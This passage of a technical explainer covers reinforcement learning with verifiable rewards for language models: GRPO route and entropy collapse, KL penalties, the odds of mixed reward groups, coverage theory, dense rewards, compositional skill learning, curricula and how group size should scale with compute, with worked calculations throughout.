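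| Total success rate | Common route | Rare route | Ratio | Rare route if the ratio stayed at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 1% | 9 | 1% |
| 50% | 48.1% | 1.9% | 25 | 5% |
| 90% | 88.8% | 1.2% | 73 | 9% |
| 99% | 98.6% | 0.4% | 238 | 9.9% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 755 | 10% |

The rare route's share grows at first, while both routes take probability from the wrong answers. It peaks just below 2% and then falls below its starting value, even though the checker rewarded the route every time. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how fast this happens but not the path the probabilities follow.

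Small groups add an element of chance. In a group of 16, the common route appears at least once 78% of the time and the rare route 15% of the time. When the rare route is missing, the update strengthens only the common one. Lochab and colleagues found that even routes with equal starting probabilities become unequal, because the update amplifies whichever one happens to come up more often.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that this collapse is inevitable whatever the optimization algorithm, but their proof covers only plain gradient steps on separate logits. Rad and colleagues find the same winner-takes-all pattern for GRPO, but they also analyze a rule that penalizes each step for its distance from the previous version of the model. This rule multiplies every probability by exp(step size × advantage), so equally rewarded routes keep the same proportions relative to each other. In a real network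 the routes share parameters, so neither rule describes its training exactly.

Experiments suggest that the effect is real and that programs can counteract it. Sinha and colleagues trained a small model to move around a grid with four equally good target regions. With GRPO, the model settled on one region, even with a bonus for varied behaviour. When they divided each reward by the share of the group that had the same outcome, the model reached all four. Lochab and colleagues added a penalty for uneven use of correct answers when training three language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. This raised pass@64 on the 2024 AIME problems by up to 10 percentage points over GRPO, with similar pass@1.

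### Entropy collapse

Researchers usually track the loss of variety with entropy, the average of −log(probability) over the tokens a model might produce next. Entropy is zero when the model always picks the same token and highest when all tokens are equally likely. In many training runs it falls steeply at the start and then slowly approaches zero, which researchers call entropy collapse. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) documents this in eleven open models trained without a KL penalty. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the run, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gains. The results fit the curve R = −a·e^H + b, where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants. At H = 0, the curve reaches a ceiling of b − a.

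The mechanism resembles that of the two routes. According to *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), rewarding a token lowers the entropy, H, if the token's probability is above e^(−H) and raises it if the probability is below. This threshold is 0.43 in the earlier example, where "cat" has a probability of 0.659, "ball" 0.242 and "car" 0.099. Rewarding "cat" therefore narrows the distribution, and rewarding "ball" or "car" widens it. The model mostly samples likely tokens, so most of the tokens it is rewarded for are likely ones.

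A related theory predicts the change in entropy at each step from the covariance between the tokens' log-probabilities and their advantages. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that this covariance correlated only weakly with the change in entropy in practice, possibly because the theory assumes a simpler optimizer than real training uses.

As the rollouts in a group become more alike, there is less to compare between them. *STARE* (2026) describes how this limits the number of useful training steps, and reports that a higher sampling temperature only delays the collapse in variety. Falling entropy can mean that the model has dropped errors, redundant phrasing or valuable correct solutions, as *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out. In the two-route example, the entropy over the three outcomes starts at 0.36. At 99% success, it is 0.08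 if the common route has displaced the rare one, but 0.38 if the two routes have kept their relative proportions. Success can therefore rise to nearly 100% without any loss of entropy, which agrees with the theoretical work that *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) reviews.

Entropy can also rise during training. In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that a sharp increase in entropy consistently accompanied breakdowns in training. Simply raising entropy is therefore not a safe remedy.

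### Keeping or dropping the penalty

A KL penalty opposes the crowding-out, but only weakly. If a model already solves the two-route question every time, abandoning the rare route raises KL by just −log 0.9, or 0.105. With β = 0.04, the resulting penalty is 0.004 of a reward point. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that the penalty discourages answers that are unlikely under the reference model, but does not penalize the current model for no longer giving valid answers. Its experiments restarted training from the best model so far and used that model as the reference. A moderate penalty still let the model collapse onto a few routes, while a very strong one (β = 1) restrained every change, good or bad.

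Stronger penalties can also reduce accuracy. In the mathematics experiments of *PrAg-PO* (2026), raising β to 0.04 delayed the breakdown of GRPO training but substantially lowered accuracy. The balance formula cannot explain this loss, because even at β = 0.04 it predicts that GRPO multiplies the odds of a correct answer by at least e⁵⁰. The penalty must have lowered accuracy in some other way, perhaps by slowing learning within a limited number of steps.

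Developers differ on whether to use the KL penalty. The reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 describe training without it, while Kimi K2's developers kept it, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. DeepSeek varied the penalty's strength by subject for *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and found that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics. It also corrected the KL estimate to make its gradient unbiased.

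The main argument for keeping a penalty is that it can make training more stable. Shah and colleagues found that it can steady asynchronous training, in which the rollouts come from older versions of the model. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), small models trained from scratch with a reward only at the end got worse over time under GRPO without a penalty. A penalty for moving away from the version that had produced the latest rollouts prevented this. Such a penalty limits how far the model moves between sets of rollouts, but it does not tie the final success rate to the base model's.

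## How likely must a correct answer be before reinforcement learning can find it?

Training with a 0/1 reward has nothing to reinforce until a rollout succeeds, however weak the KL penalty is. Researchers often say only that the starting probability of success must be "non-negligible". The probability needed depends on how many answers the training program samples, how many questions it covers, and how long it runs.

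### The chance of a mixed group

A group gives GRPO a reward signal only if it is mixed, meaning that it contains at least one correct and one wrong answer. If the rollouts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all G of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G and all succeed with probability p^G. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

P(mixed) = 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

| Success rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 | G = 512 |
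|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% | 40% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.16% | 0.6% | 5% |

When p is small, the last term is negligible, and the chance of a mixed group is about G × p as long as that product is well below 1. If the success rate is ten times lower, the group must then be ten times larger to have the same chance of being mixed. A 50% chance requires about 0.7/p rollouts, and a 95% chance requires about 3/p. For p = 0.1%, that is roughly 700 and 3,000 rollouts on a single question.

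The formula gives the same values for 99% as for 1%, so questions can also be too easy. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working backwards from the result. When a puzzle asked for an unknown starting number, the model solved nearly all the short versions (two to five steps) and 39% of the long ones (six to nine). Reinforcement learning on short puzzles, with groups of eight, lowered its accuracy on the long versions to 26%. Training on long puzzles instead raised it to 96%. At a success rate of 39%, about 98% of groups are mixed, compared with 8% at 99%. This difference may not fully explain the results, since the short training set also included a second type of puzzle that the model solved only a little more than half the time.

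### Many questions and many passes

A training set with many questions offers many chances of a first success. Suppose it has Q questions, all with the same small success rate p, and the program goes through them E times. As long as p stays the same, the expected number of mixed groups is

Q × E × P(mixed) ≈ p × (Q × E × G)

The product in brackets is the total number of rollouts. With groups of eight, a question at p = 0.1% yields a mixed group about once in 125 passes, so a thousand such questions yield about eight per pass. If the success rate on every question in DeepSeek's R1-Zero run had stayed at one in a million, the run's 5.3 million answers would have included only about five correct ones.

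A success on one question helps with the others only if they have something in common. Otherwise, the model has to succeed on each one separately. If a thousand questions all need the same missing trick, for example, the first reward makes that trick more likely on all of them. How likely a correct answer must be at the start therefore depends partly on the training set.

An average success rate can also mislead because, for any given average, differences between questions lower the share of mixed groups. Suppose a base model has a success rate of 10% on a tenth of the questions and zero on the rest, which averages 1%. With groups of eight, 5.7% of the groups are mixed, compared with 8% in the table. With groups of 512, only 10% are mixed, compared with 99%, because no group size helps where the success rate is zero.

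Sampling can't prove that a model's success rate is zero. After n failures in a row, the rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ten thousand failures rule out rates above roughly 0.03%, but a long training run can still find answers rarer than that.

### What low loss leaves open

Pre-training determines how much probability the correct answers have at the start. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a measure of this. Let π be a distribution of good answers and π̂ the distribution of the pre-trained model. For a budget of N samples, the coverage profile is

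Cov_N = probability that π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N

where x is a random question and y an answer drawn from π. It is the share of good answers to which the model gives at most 1/N of their probability under π, so a low value means good coverage. In the simplest case, each question has one correct answer and π always gives it. The ratio is then 1/p, and Cov_N is the share of questions with a success rate of 1/N or less.

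Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, in which a program draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. They have no such proof for reinforcement learning, and say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

Developers usually judge pre-training by its loss, the average of −log π̂ over the tokens of the text. Two models can have the same average loss even if one of them almost never answers some questions correctly. Suppose each question in a set has one correct answer. One model gives that answer a probability of 0.4 on every question, while a second gives it a probability of 1 on nine questions out of ten and 0.0001 on the tenth. Counted over whole answers, the first model's average loss is −ln 0.4 = 0.92, and the second's is 0.1 × (−ln 0.0001), which is also 0.92. With groups of eight, 98% of the first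 model's groups contain both correct and wrong answers. The second model's groups are all correct on the easy questions and almost always all wrong on the hard ones. Reinforcement learning could raise the first model's accuracy from 40% to nearly 100%, while the second's would probably stay at 90%.

Low loss does give some guarantee. Let KL be the average of log(π/π̂) over good answers, which is the loss minus the part that no model could avoid. Chen and colleagues show that

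Cov_N ≤ KL / ln(N/e)

Guaranteeing that at most a share ε of good answers is uncovered therefore takes about exp(KL/ε) samples. KL adds up over the tokens of an answer, so it tends to grow with length. With KL = 10 and ε = 0.1, the guarantee requires about e¹⁰⁰ samples, far more than anyone could draw. In the paper's experiments on a graph-reasoning task, KL kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse. Coverage predicted pass@N better than KL did for large N.

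### Why next-token training still improves coverage

Coverage is usually much better than this bound suggests, because the logarithm heavily penalizes uncovered answers. If a model leaves a share c of good answers uncovered, about c × n of the n answers in a training set have at most 1/N of their true probability under the model. Each of these lowers the model's total log-probability by at least ln N compared with the true distribution, so the total shortfall is about c × n × ln N.

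Training looks for the model with the highest total. If the true distribution is among the candidates, the chosen model must score at least as high as it does, so the model has to make up the shortfall on the remaining answers. Chen and colleagues prove that the flexibility of the model family limits how much it can gain there. For a simple family with d adjustable parameters, the uncovered share falls roughly as d/n, almost regardless of how long the answers are. This result applies to the best-fitting model. Plain gradient descent, which processes one example at a time, can do worse on long sequences, but rescaling the gradients provably removes this dependence on length.

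A model can still miss rare answers. If an answer occurs once in a million texts, a sample of 100,000 texts will probably not contain it, and a model that reproduces the observed frequencies gives it a probability of zero. KL is then infinite, while Cov_N rises by only one in a million. A model can therefore have good coverage of the text as a whole and still have no chance of answering a particular hard question. The theory also assumes that the pre-training text contains good solutions reasonably often, which is doubtful for the hardest problems.

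### Whether a cleverer search would help

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study whether better exploration can make up for poor coverage. They count two costs separately: the answers a program samples from the model and the answers it submits to the checker. Their coverage coefficient C is the largest factor by which the best KL-penalized model raises the probability of any answer above its value in the reference model. For one question with a 0/1 reward, the balance formula gives

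C = exp(1/β) / (1 − p + p × exp(1/β))

With a weak penalty, reinforcement learning can multiply the probability of a correct answer by close to 1/p, where p is the probability before training. At p = 1%, the multiplier is 60 for a penalty weight of β = 0.2 and 100 for β = 0.04.

Foster and colleagues prove that every algorithm in their framework needs a number of samples at least on the order of the smaller of C and exp(R/β), where R is the highest possible reward. The number of checks need not depend on C. An algorithm that seeks out informative answers can need far fewer checks than one that samples from the current model and waits for a success. This helps when a person or a slow proof checker has to judge each answer. In school mathematics, where a program can compare two numbers almost instantly, most of the computation goes into the sampling that no algorithm can avoid.

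The proof describes the worst case for a simplified class of models, in a setting equivalent to training only the last layer of a network. Under further assumptions, exploring one token at a time makes the difficulty depend on the coverage of single tokens instead of whole answers. For example, if an answer has ten tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.1, it produces the whole answer about once in ten billion tries, but finds the right token at each step about once in ten tries.

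### The same starting rate with different outcomes

In the film-quotation experiment of Clay and colleagues, Qwen2-7B started at 3.52% and learned the quotation almost perfectly, though it made no visible progress for about 40 steps. Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.48% and reached only 10%. Without fine-tuning, Qwen2-1.5B went from 0.31% to 0.71%. When it was first fine-tuned on the quotation, it started at 8.0% and reached 92.5%.

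The difference in starting success rates can explain most of the gap without the strict threshold that Clay and colleagues describe. In the one-question growth model with division by the standard deviation, the training time that raises a success rate from 0.48% to 10% raises one that starts at 3.52% to about 98%. The slower model may simply have stopped early on the same curve. The fit is rough, since the same calculation predicts 2.4% for Qwen2-1.5B, and the three models may learn at different speeds. Group size would also matter, but the paper does not report it for these runs. With groups of eight, 25% of groups would contain both correct and incorrect answers at the 3.52% start, compared with 4% at the 0.48% start. With groups of 64, those shares would be 90% and 27%.

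The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single problem from the 2025 AIME competition. It asks how many pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y). The first factor is zero for 51 pairs and the second for 67. Both are zero at (0, 0), so the answer is 51 + 67 − 1 = 117. Before training, the model answered correctly in 3.9% of 128 attempts. Rewarding only the final answer raised the success rate to 10.2%.

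This starting percentage was slightly higher than the one from which Qwen2-7B learned the quotation almost perfectly. The two runs differ in model, task and length of answer, so comparing them doesn't show why the outcomes differed, but it does show that no single starting percentage separates success from failure.

### Credit for partial progress

The rewards so far were sparse, because a rollout received no reward unless it was completely right. A dense reward also gives partial credit for coming close. For the quotation, Clay and colleagues counted the single-character edits needed to turn the output into the target, divided that count by the length of the longer text, and subtracted the result from one. With this reward, Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8%, compared with 10.0% under the sparse reward, and Qwen2-1.5B reached 7.0%, compared with 0.71%.

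For the AIME problem, a language model with 32 billion parameters checked each solution for five milestones, such as finding the relation between x and y or subtracting the double-counted pair. The milestones were worth, in order, 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. A correct final answer earned 1, and the near miss 118 earned 0.6. With this reward, the success rate of the model being trained rose from 3.9% to 92.2%. Some of its solutions combined partial steps differently from the researchers' own solution.

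Dense rewards give a training signal even when every answer in a group is wrong, as long as some are less wrong than others. Repeated updates can then move the model towards answers it almost never sampled before. This works only if learning to give nearly right answers leads the model towards right ones. Models fine-tuned on the quotation produced an exact match less often under the dense reward than under the sparse one, probably because a close imitation already received nearly the full reward.

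No model that started with a measured rate of 0% produced its target, even with a dense reward. This includes the unmodified Qwen3-8B on the quotation and several models deliberately trained away from the target. One of these raised its average reward on the AIME problem to about 0.6 without ever giving the right answer. Answering 118 earns that reward, as does completing all five milestones, so the model may have converged on a partial success. Clay and colleagues conclude that dense rewards can teach behaviors with vanishing probability in the base model. Their results support this for rates of a few tenths of a percent, but not for targets that the model never produced in testing.

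### Knowing the parts without the whole

A model may be able to carry out every step of a solution and still almost never produce the whole solution. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine steps it can already perform. They wrote 25 string operations, such as removing vowels or reversing the letters, gave them meaningless names, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to apply each one from its name alone. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on nested pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)), rewarding only the correct final string. The test problems used operations that did not appear in the reinforcement learning stage.

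The trained model solved 64% of new pairs. Its accuracy on three nested operations rose from 5% to around 30%, and on four from 1% to 15%, although it had trained on no more than two. Training on single operations raised accuracy on those to about 90% but left it near zero for three or more. *OMEGA* (2025) likewise reports that, in mathematics, models that had become good at two separate skills through reinforcement learning mostly failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that practice on single skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them, and that practice on the combined tasks also improves the single skills.

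Yuan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning taught a new skill. A model trained on single operations and pairs beat its starting model on five nested operations by 4 percentage points at pass@1 and by about 25 at pass@1024. If training had only made existing solutions more frequent, this lead should have shrunk with more attempts. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a similar gain for a model trained on chains of symbol replacements. After training with a final-answer reward, the model solved problems that the pre-trained model rarely solved even with far more samples.

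But the fine-tuned Llama model could already solve many of the pairs before reinforcement learning, when given enough attempts. The researchers sampled 16 attempts per problem and discarded groups that were all correct or all wrong. Even at a success rate of 5%, the starting level for three operations, 56% of groups would contain both correct and wrong answers. Training could therefore reward correct answers to pairs, and the skill then spread to deeper problems.

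Finding correct answers was not enough. The researchers also tried rejection fine-tuning, which samples answers to the same pairs, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. The resulting model reached only 15% on new pairs and never more than 2.6% on three operations. One possible reason is that imitation never makes wrong answers less likely. Most of the starting model's failures on three operations came from ignoring the nesting, and reinforcement learning on pairs eliminated that error.

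The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy on three-number puzzles was 35% after training on nested string operations, compared with about 17% without that training. A model that had not first learned the basic arithmetic of the puzzle gained nothing.

### When mastery of the parts is not enough

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested the same idea on three smaller models and varied how often they could solve the full problem at the start. The task has two operations on a five-digit string: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit (dropping any carry). Each problem chains two to four operations, with at least one of each kind. Qu fine-tuned the models on one operation, or on both separately, then gave some of them 100 or 300 worked examples of chains. Every version then received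 the same 150 GRPO updates, with a reward only if every step was right. The table gives pass@1 on 150 new problems before and after GRPO, averaged over three runs.

| Fine-tuning before GRPO | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| One operation, 100 chains | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| One operation, 300 chains | 0.3 → 17% | 0.1 → 23% | 0.5 → 40% |
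| Both operations | 0 → 0% | 0 → 48% | 0 → 0% |
| Both operations, 100 chains | 6 → 45% | 55 → 98% | 5 → 31% |
| Both operations, 300 chains | 75 → 99% | 96 → 99% | 19 → 87% |

The two Qwen models trained on both operations applied each one almost perfectly, but they never solved a test chain before GRPO and learned nothing from it. A hundred worked chains were enough to change this. Models that had learned only one operation needed 300, and they still failed to perform the other operation by itself. Qu's separate tests of the operations therefore missed a skill that the models could use inside a chain. Qu accepts that the experiments do not show that measuring the operations separately adds any predictive power beyond the full-solution rate.

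Gemma is the exception, since it mastered both operations, solved no test chain before training and still reached 48%. Qu checked the training records and found that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of the six only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000 samples. At that rate, the 9,600-sample test before training had about a 64% chance of containing no successes. The zero in the table was therefore compatible with a small positive rate, and GRPO evidently found enough of these rare successes to start learning. After training, pass@64 was 50%, barely above pass@1, so the trained models solved about half the problems almost every time and the rest almost never.

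The number of problems a model can sometimes solve may matter as much as its average success rate. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the one with both operations and 100 chains started with a pass@1 of 4.6%, compared with 0.5% for the one with a single operation and 300 chains. But the second model initially solved slightly more of the problems within 64 attempts (9.3% compared with 7.3%), and it scored higher after reinforcement learning (40% compared with 31%). The initial difference within 64 attempts is only three problems out of 150, so this is weak evidence at most.

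Krishnamurthy and colleagues found a similar dependence on worked examples in their arithmetic puzzles. They trained a model by reinforcement learning on chains of three to five puzzles, each using the result of the one before. Accuracy rose substantially if the earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two, but did not improve if it had included only single puzzles. They see this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The mixed-group formula may reconcile the two. Yuan and colleagues rewarded chains of two, which their eight-billion-parameter model could sometimes solve, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of three or more, using a much smaller model and groups of eight. Neither team varied both the length of the training chains and the size of the model, so this explanation remains untested.

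### Help from a stronger model

Worked examples can also come from a stronger model and cover only questions that the learner rarely or never solves. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) first sample up to 256 answers to each training problem and sort the problems by how many attempts the model needs to get one right. They choose ten problems that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it does not solve in 256, and fine-tune it on the stronger model's solutions to these twenty. They then train it with GRPO on a range of difficulties that includes both solvable and unsolved problems. They run this cycle three times, sorting the problems again in each round.

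The researchers tested this on five models with seven or eight billion parameters, using two years of AIME and MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. On average, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, whereas plain GRPO lowered it by 0.5 points. Across the five models, 538 test problems had gone unsolved in 256 attempts before training, and the trained models solved 226 of these.

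Some of that movement is probably luck. A problem with a success rate of 0.2% goes unsolved in 256 attempts about 60% of the time, so it can change status without any change in the model. The total number of unsolved problems fell from 538 to 350, so 38 problems went from solved to unsolved. The net gain of 188 is still large, but for Qwen3-8B, plain GRPO did better than Cai and colleagues' full method on four of the six scores and tied on one. They compare the full method only with the starting model and plain GRPO, so the results do not separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from that of choosing the right problems.

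### Choosing a remedy

Dense rewards let the model learn from groups of failed attempts without first raising the success rate. Worked examples raise the success rate, so an ordinary 0/1 reward is enough afterwards. A curriculum directs rollouts to questions where a group is likely to contain both correct and incorrect answers, and Cai and colleagues' version adds worked examples for questions where it is not.

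Which of these methods is practical depends on what the developers know. The AIME reward required someone to have solved the problem and broken the solution into steps, which is reasonable for one problem but laborious for thousands. Qu could easily get a few hundred worked chains because a program could write them. The curriculum uses only twenty teacher solutions per round, but it needs a model that can already solve problems the learner cannot, and up to 256 samples per problem to find the right ones.

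If nobody has solved a problem, a model has no worked solutions to imitate. Developers can still give partial credit where a checker can measure progress, as Sun and colleagues did by counting the tests a program passed. They can also train on easier problems and hope that the skill spreads to harder ones, as it did from two nested operations to four. Or they can sample more rollouts, though the number needed grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the success rate. At a success rate of 0.01%, a 95% chance of at least one correct answer takes about 30,000 rollouts.

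## How many answers should be sampled per question as compute grows?

Larger groups are more likely to contain a rare correct answer, but they use up rollouts that could have paid for more updates or more questions. If each batch contains B questions and training makes M updates, the sampling compute, counted in rollouts, is

C = B × G × M

With one million rollouts in total and 32 questions per batch, sampling 8 answers per question allows about 3,900 updates, while sampling 512 allows 61.

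### What a larger group changes

Without the division by the standard deviation, G affects the noise in the update but not its average, apart from a factor of (G − 1)/G that the learning rate can absorb. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *IsoCompute Playbook* that the variance of the gradient estimate for a question falls as 1/G, so a group four times as large halves the typical error. The number of correct answers also varies less relative to its average as the group grows. At a success rate of 10%, a group of 8 contains 0.8 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of 0.85. In a group of 512, the average is 51 and the standard deviation is 6.8, or 13% of the average.

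For a fixed model, 512 rollouts on a question contain the same number of correct answers on average, whether they form one group or 64 groups of 8. During training, small groups have an advantage because an early success can improve the model before it samples the next group.

Theory for a single question therefore favors small groups. Cheng and colleagues consider an idealized model with a separate logit for every answer. After t updates, its remaining distance from the best possible performance is of the order

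a/(G × t) + b/t

where b is much smaller than a. Only the product G × t matters in the first term, but the second shrinks only with more updates. For a given number of rollouts, the formula recommends making more updates with smaller groups. In experiments with thousands of questions, Cheng and colleagues found the opposite once the budget was large.

### The best group size rises with the budget

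Their experiments took about 120,000 hours on Nvidia H200 processors. Most used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model that had already been fine-tuned. The researchers sorted mathematics problems by how often this model solved them in 16 attempts. The easy set contained 6,000 problems with success rates of 30% to 60%, and the hard set contained 5,000 that the model solved at most once.

The researchers tried group sizes from 8 to 2,048 and batches of 32 to 1,024 questions, with at most 65,536 rollouts per update on the easy set and 16,384 on the hard set. They scaled the learning rate with the square root of the number of rollouts per update. In a preliminary test, training was slower with a constant rate and unstable with a proportional one. For each group size, they plotted the average success rate on 300 held-out problems against compute, then noted which group size had the highest success rate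 at each compute budget.

With 32 questions per batch, sampling a small group of answers per question improved performance fastest at first, but the gains leveled off and larger groups overtook small ones. The best group size rose with compute along an S-shaped curve when both were plotted on logarithmic scales. On the easy set, the best size leveled off at 512, and groups of 2,048 brought no further gain. On the hard set, it leveled off at 128, according to an earlier web version by Cheng and colleagues, and groups of 512 gave a worse final result.

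The value is lower for hard problems even though larger groups are more likely to include a rare success. At a success rate of 0.01%, quadrupling the rollouts from 128 to 512 raises the chance of a mixed group only from 1.3% to 5%. Cheng and colleagues argue that the rollouts are more useful for extra updates on problems the model can already solve occasionally.

The value of 512 does not carry over to other models or training sets. With 500 easy problems instead of 6,000, the best group size peaked at 256, and groups of 512 led to overfitting. In the web version, Qwen3-4B-Instruct did best on its own easy problems with groups of 64, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with groups of 16. With groups of 128, both models stopped improving or got worse on held-out problems while their training rewards kept rising.

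In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), Tan, Geng and colleagues saw the same trend over a much narrower range. They trained seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 answers per question. Groups of 32 gave the lowest error rate for a given number of training questions. When compute was held equal instead, small groups were best at low budgets and large groups at high budgets.

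### Larger groups after a plateau

The strongest case for sampling very large numbers of answers per question comes from a model that had stopped improving. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) started from a version of the ProRL model after 3,000 updates with 16 answers per question. Further training with 16 answers made its mathematics results worse, but training with 512 improved them steadily. *BroRL* compared only these two sizes on a single model, so it does not show whether 64 or 128 would have been enough.

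Larger groups also nearly doubled the throughput, because generating many answers at once kept the processors busy instead of waiting for memory, and because the DAPO filter discarded fewer groups. This benefit does not show up when runs are compared only by number of rollouts.

Liu and colleagues explain the result with a model of one update on a single token. Raising the probability of sampled correct tokens and lowering that of sampled wrong ones always increases the total probability of correct tokens. But probabilities must add up to 1, so the update also changes the probabilities of unsampled tokens, which can reduce the total for correct tokens. For a token with probability p, the expected size of its unsampled contribution is p²(1 − p)^G, which shrinks as the group size G grows.

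In the earlier two-route example, a route with a probability of 1% is missing from 85% of groups of 16 but from only 0.6% of groups of 512. With a large group, a correct route is therefore much less likely to lose probability just because it was not sampled. Large groups cannot prevent the rest of the crowding-out, which occurs even with the exact gradient. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, no correct token lost probability when groups were very large, but nearly all the correct tokens started out equally likely.

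### Consistency on easy questions, first successes on hard ones

Cheng and colleagues also scored the models on best@4, which is another name for pass@4, and worst@4, the share of problems for which all four answers are correct. On the easy set, worst@4 benefited from larger groups than best@4 did, while on the hard set the reverse was true.

Part of this contrast follows from the starting success rates. On an easy problem, the model usually gets at least one of four samples right already, so training mainly improves consistency. If the success rate rises from 50% to 80%, best@4 rises only from 94% to 99.8%, while worst@4 rises from 6% to 41%. On a hard problem, training mainly raises the chance of getting any sample right. If the success rate rises from 0.1% to 10%, best@4 rises from 0.4% to 34%, while worst@4 stays near zero.

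The researchers also trained on problems that the model had failed 128 times in a row. Best@4 kept improving with larger groups, but worst@4 was highest with groups of 64 and lower with 256. A developer who wants a model that occasionally solves very hard problems should therefore choose larger groups than one who wants reliable answers. A model with a success rate of about 2% could still fail 128 times in a row, so the result doesn't show that large groups create new abilities.

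### Interference between questions

The advice for a single question reverses when a model trains on many questions. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to interference, which occurs when an update that helps with one question makes the model worse at another. This can happen even when every update is correct for the questions in its batch, because the model uses the same parameters for every question.

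On the easy set, every problem started with a success rate of at least 30%, yet some ended close to zero. After the same number of rollouts, training with groups of 8 answers per problem had moved success rates towards the extremes, with many problems near 100% and others near zero. Groups of 128 produced more even progress. On the hard set, training with small groups reached perfect success rates on some problems but left many unsolved, while large groups left fewer with no successes.

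A possible reason is that, with small groups, a hard problem often contributes nothing to the update, so nothing offsets the damage that updates on other problems do to the model's performance on it. By the mixed-group formula, a problem with a 5% success rate produces a mixed group 34% of the time with 8 rollouts, but 99.9% of the time with 128.

However, interference may not explain the whole difference. In the web version's easy-set comparison, the small groups made 16 passes through the problems and the large groups made only one. The learning rate also differed, because it depended on the number of rollouts per update. A cleaner test would vary G while keeping the number of passes and the learning rate fixed, although the larger groups would then use more compute.

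In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues tested whether large groups help because they give a more accurate average reward. They compared three versions with 128 questions per batch. One used groups of 256 answers, one used groups of 64, and the third computed advantages from 256 answers but updated the model on a random 64 of them. Training on all 256 answers did best. The third version did about as well as groups of 64, so the more accurate average helped little.

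Zhou and colleagues found something similar when they measured the gradient error directly on 500 arithmetic problems. With only 8 rollouts per question, GRPO's error was close to that of an algorithm given the true success rates. Cheng and colleagues conclude that large groups help mainly by broadening exploration. But updating on 256 answers instead of 64 also halves the typical sampling error in the gradient, and their experiment does not separate the two effects.

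Easy and hard problems also interfere with each other. Training only on problems with no success in 128 attempts made the model much worse at easier ones. Replacing half of the training set with easy problems prevented most of this loss and lowered the score on hard problems by only about 2%, according to the web version. Adding very easy problems, with success rates of 60% to 90%, did not help.

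### Regularization depends on difficulty

Cheng and colleagues tested a KL penalty together with an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for keeping its next-token probabilities spread out. On the easy problem set, this combination gave the highest reward and prevented an early loss of variety, but on the hard set it made training unstable, and removing both terms gave better results.

The KL penalty and the entropy bonus have more influence when correct answers are rare. With a success rate of 3% and groups of 16, 61% of groups contain no correct answer. In those groups, the reward has no effect on the update, but the two terms still change the model. Switching them off for groups with identical rewards made training on the hard set more stable, but not as stable as removing them altogether. The researchers therefore used both terms for easy problems and neither for hard or mixed sets.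 On the easy set, the best group size still rose with compute when they left both terms out.

### When the rollouts per update are fixed

Zhou and colleagues reach a conclusion that seems to contradict all this, namely that the best group size does not depend on the budget. They bound the error in the gradient estimate by

c₁/B + c₂/(B × G) + c₃/(B × G²)

The constant c₁ measures how much the gradient differs between questions, c₂ the randomness of the sampled answers, and c₃ the extra error from using the group average in place of the true success rate. Suppose each update has a fixed number of rollouts, R = B × G. Replacing B with R/G gives

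(c₁G + c₂ + c₃/G) / R

Larger groups increase the first term, because the batch then covers fewer questions, and decrease the last term. The sum is smallest at G = √(c₃/c₁) for any R.

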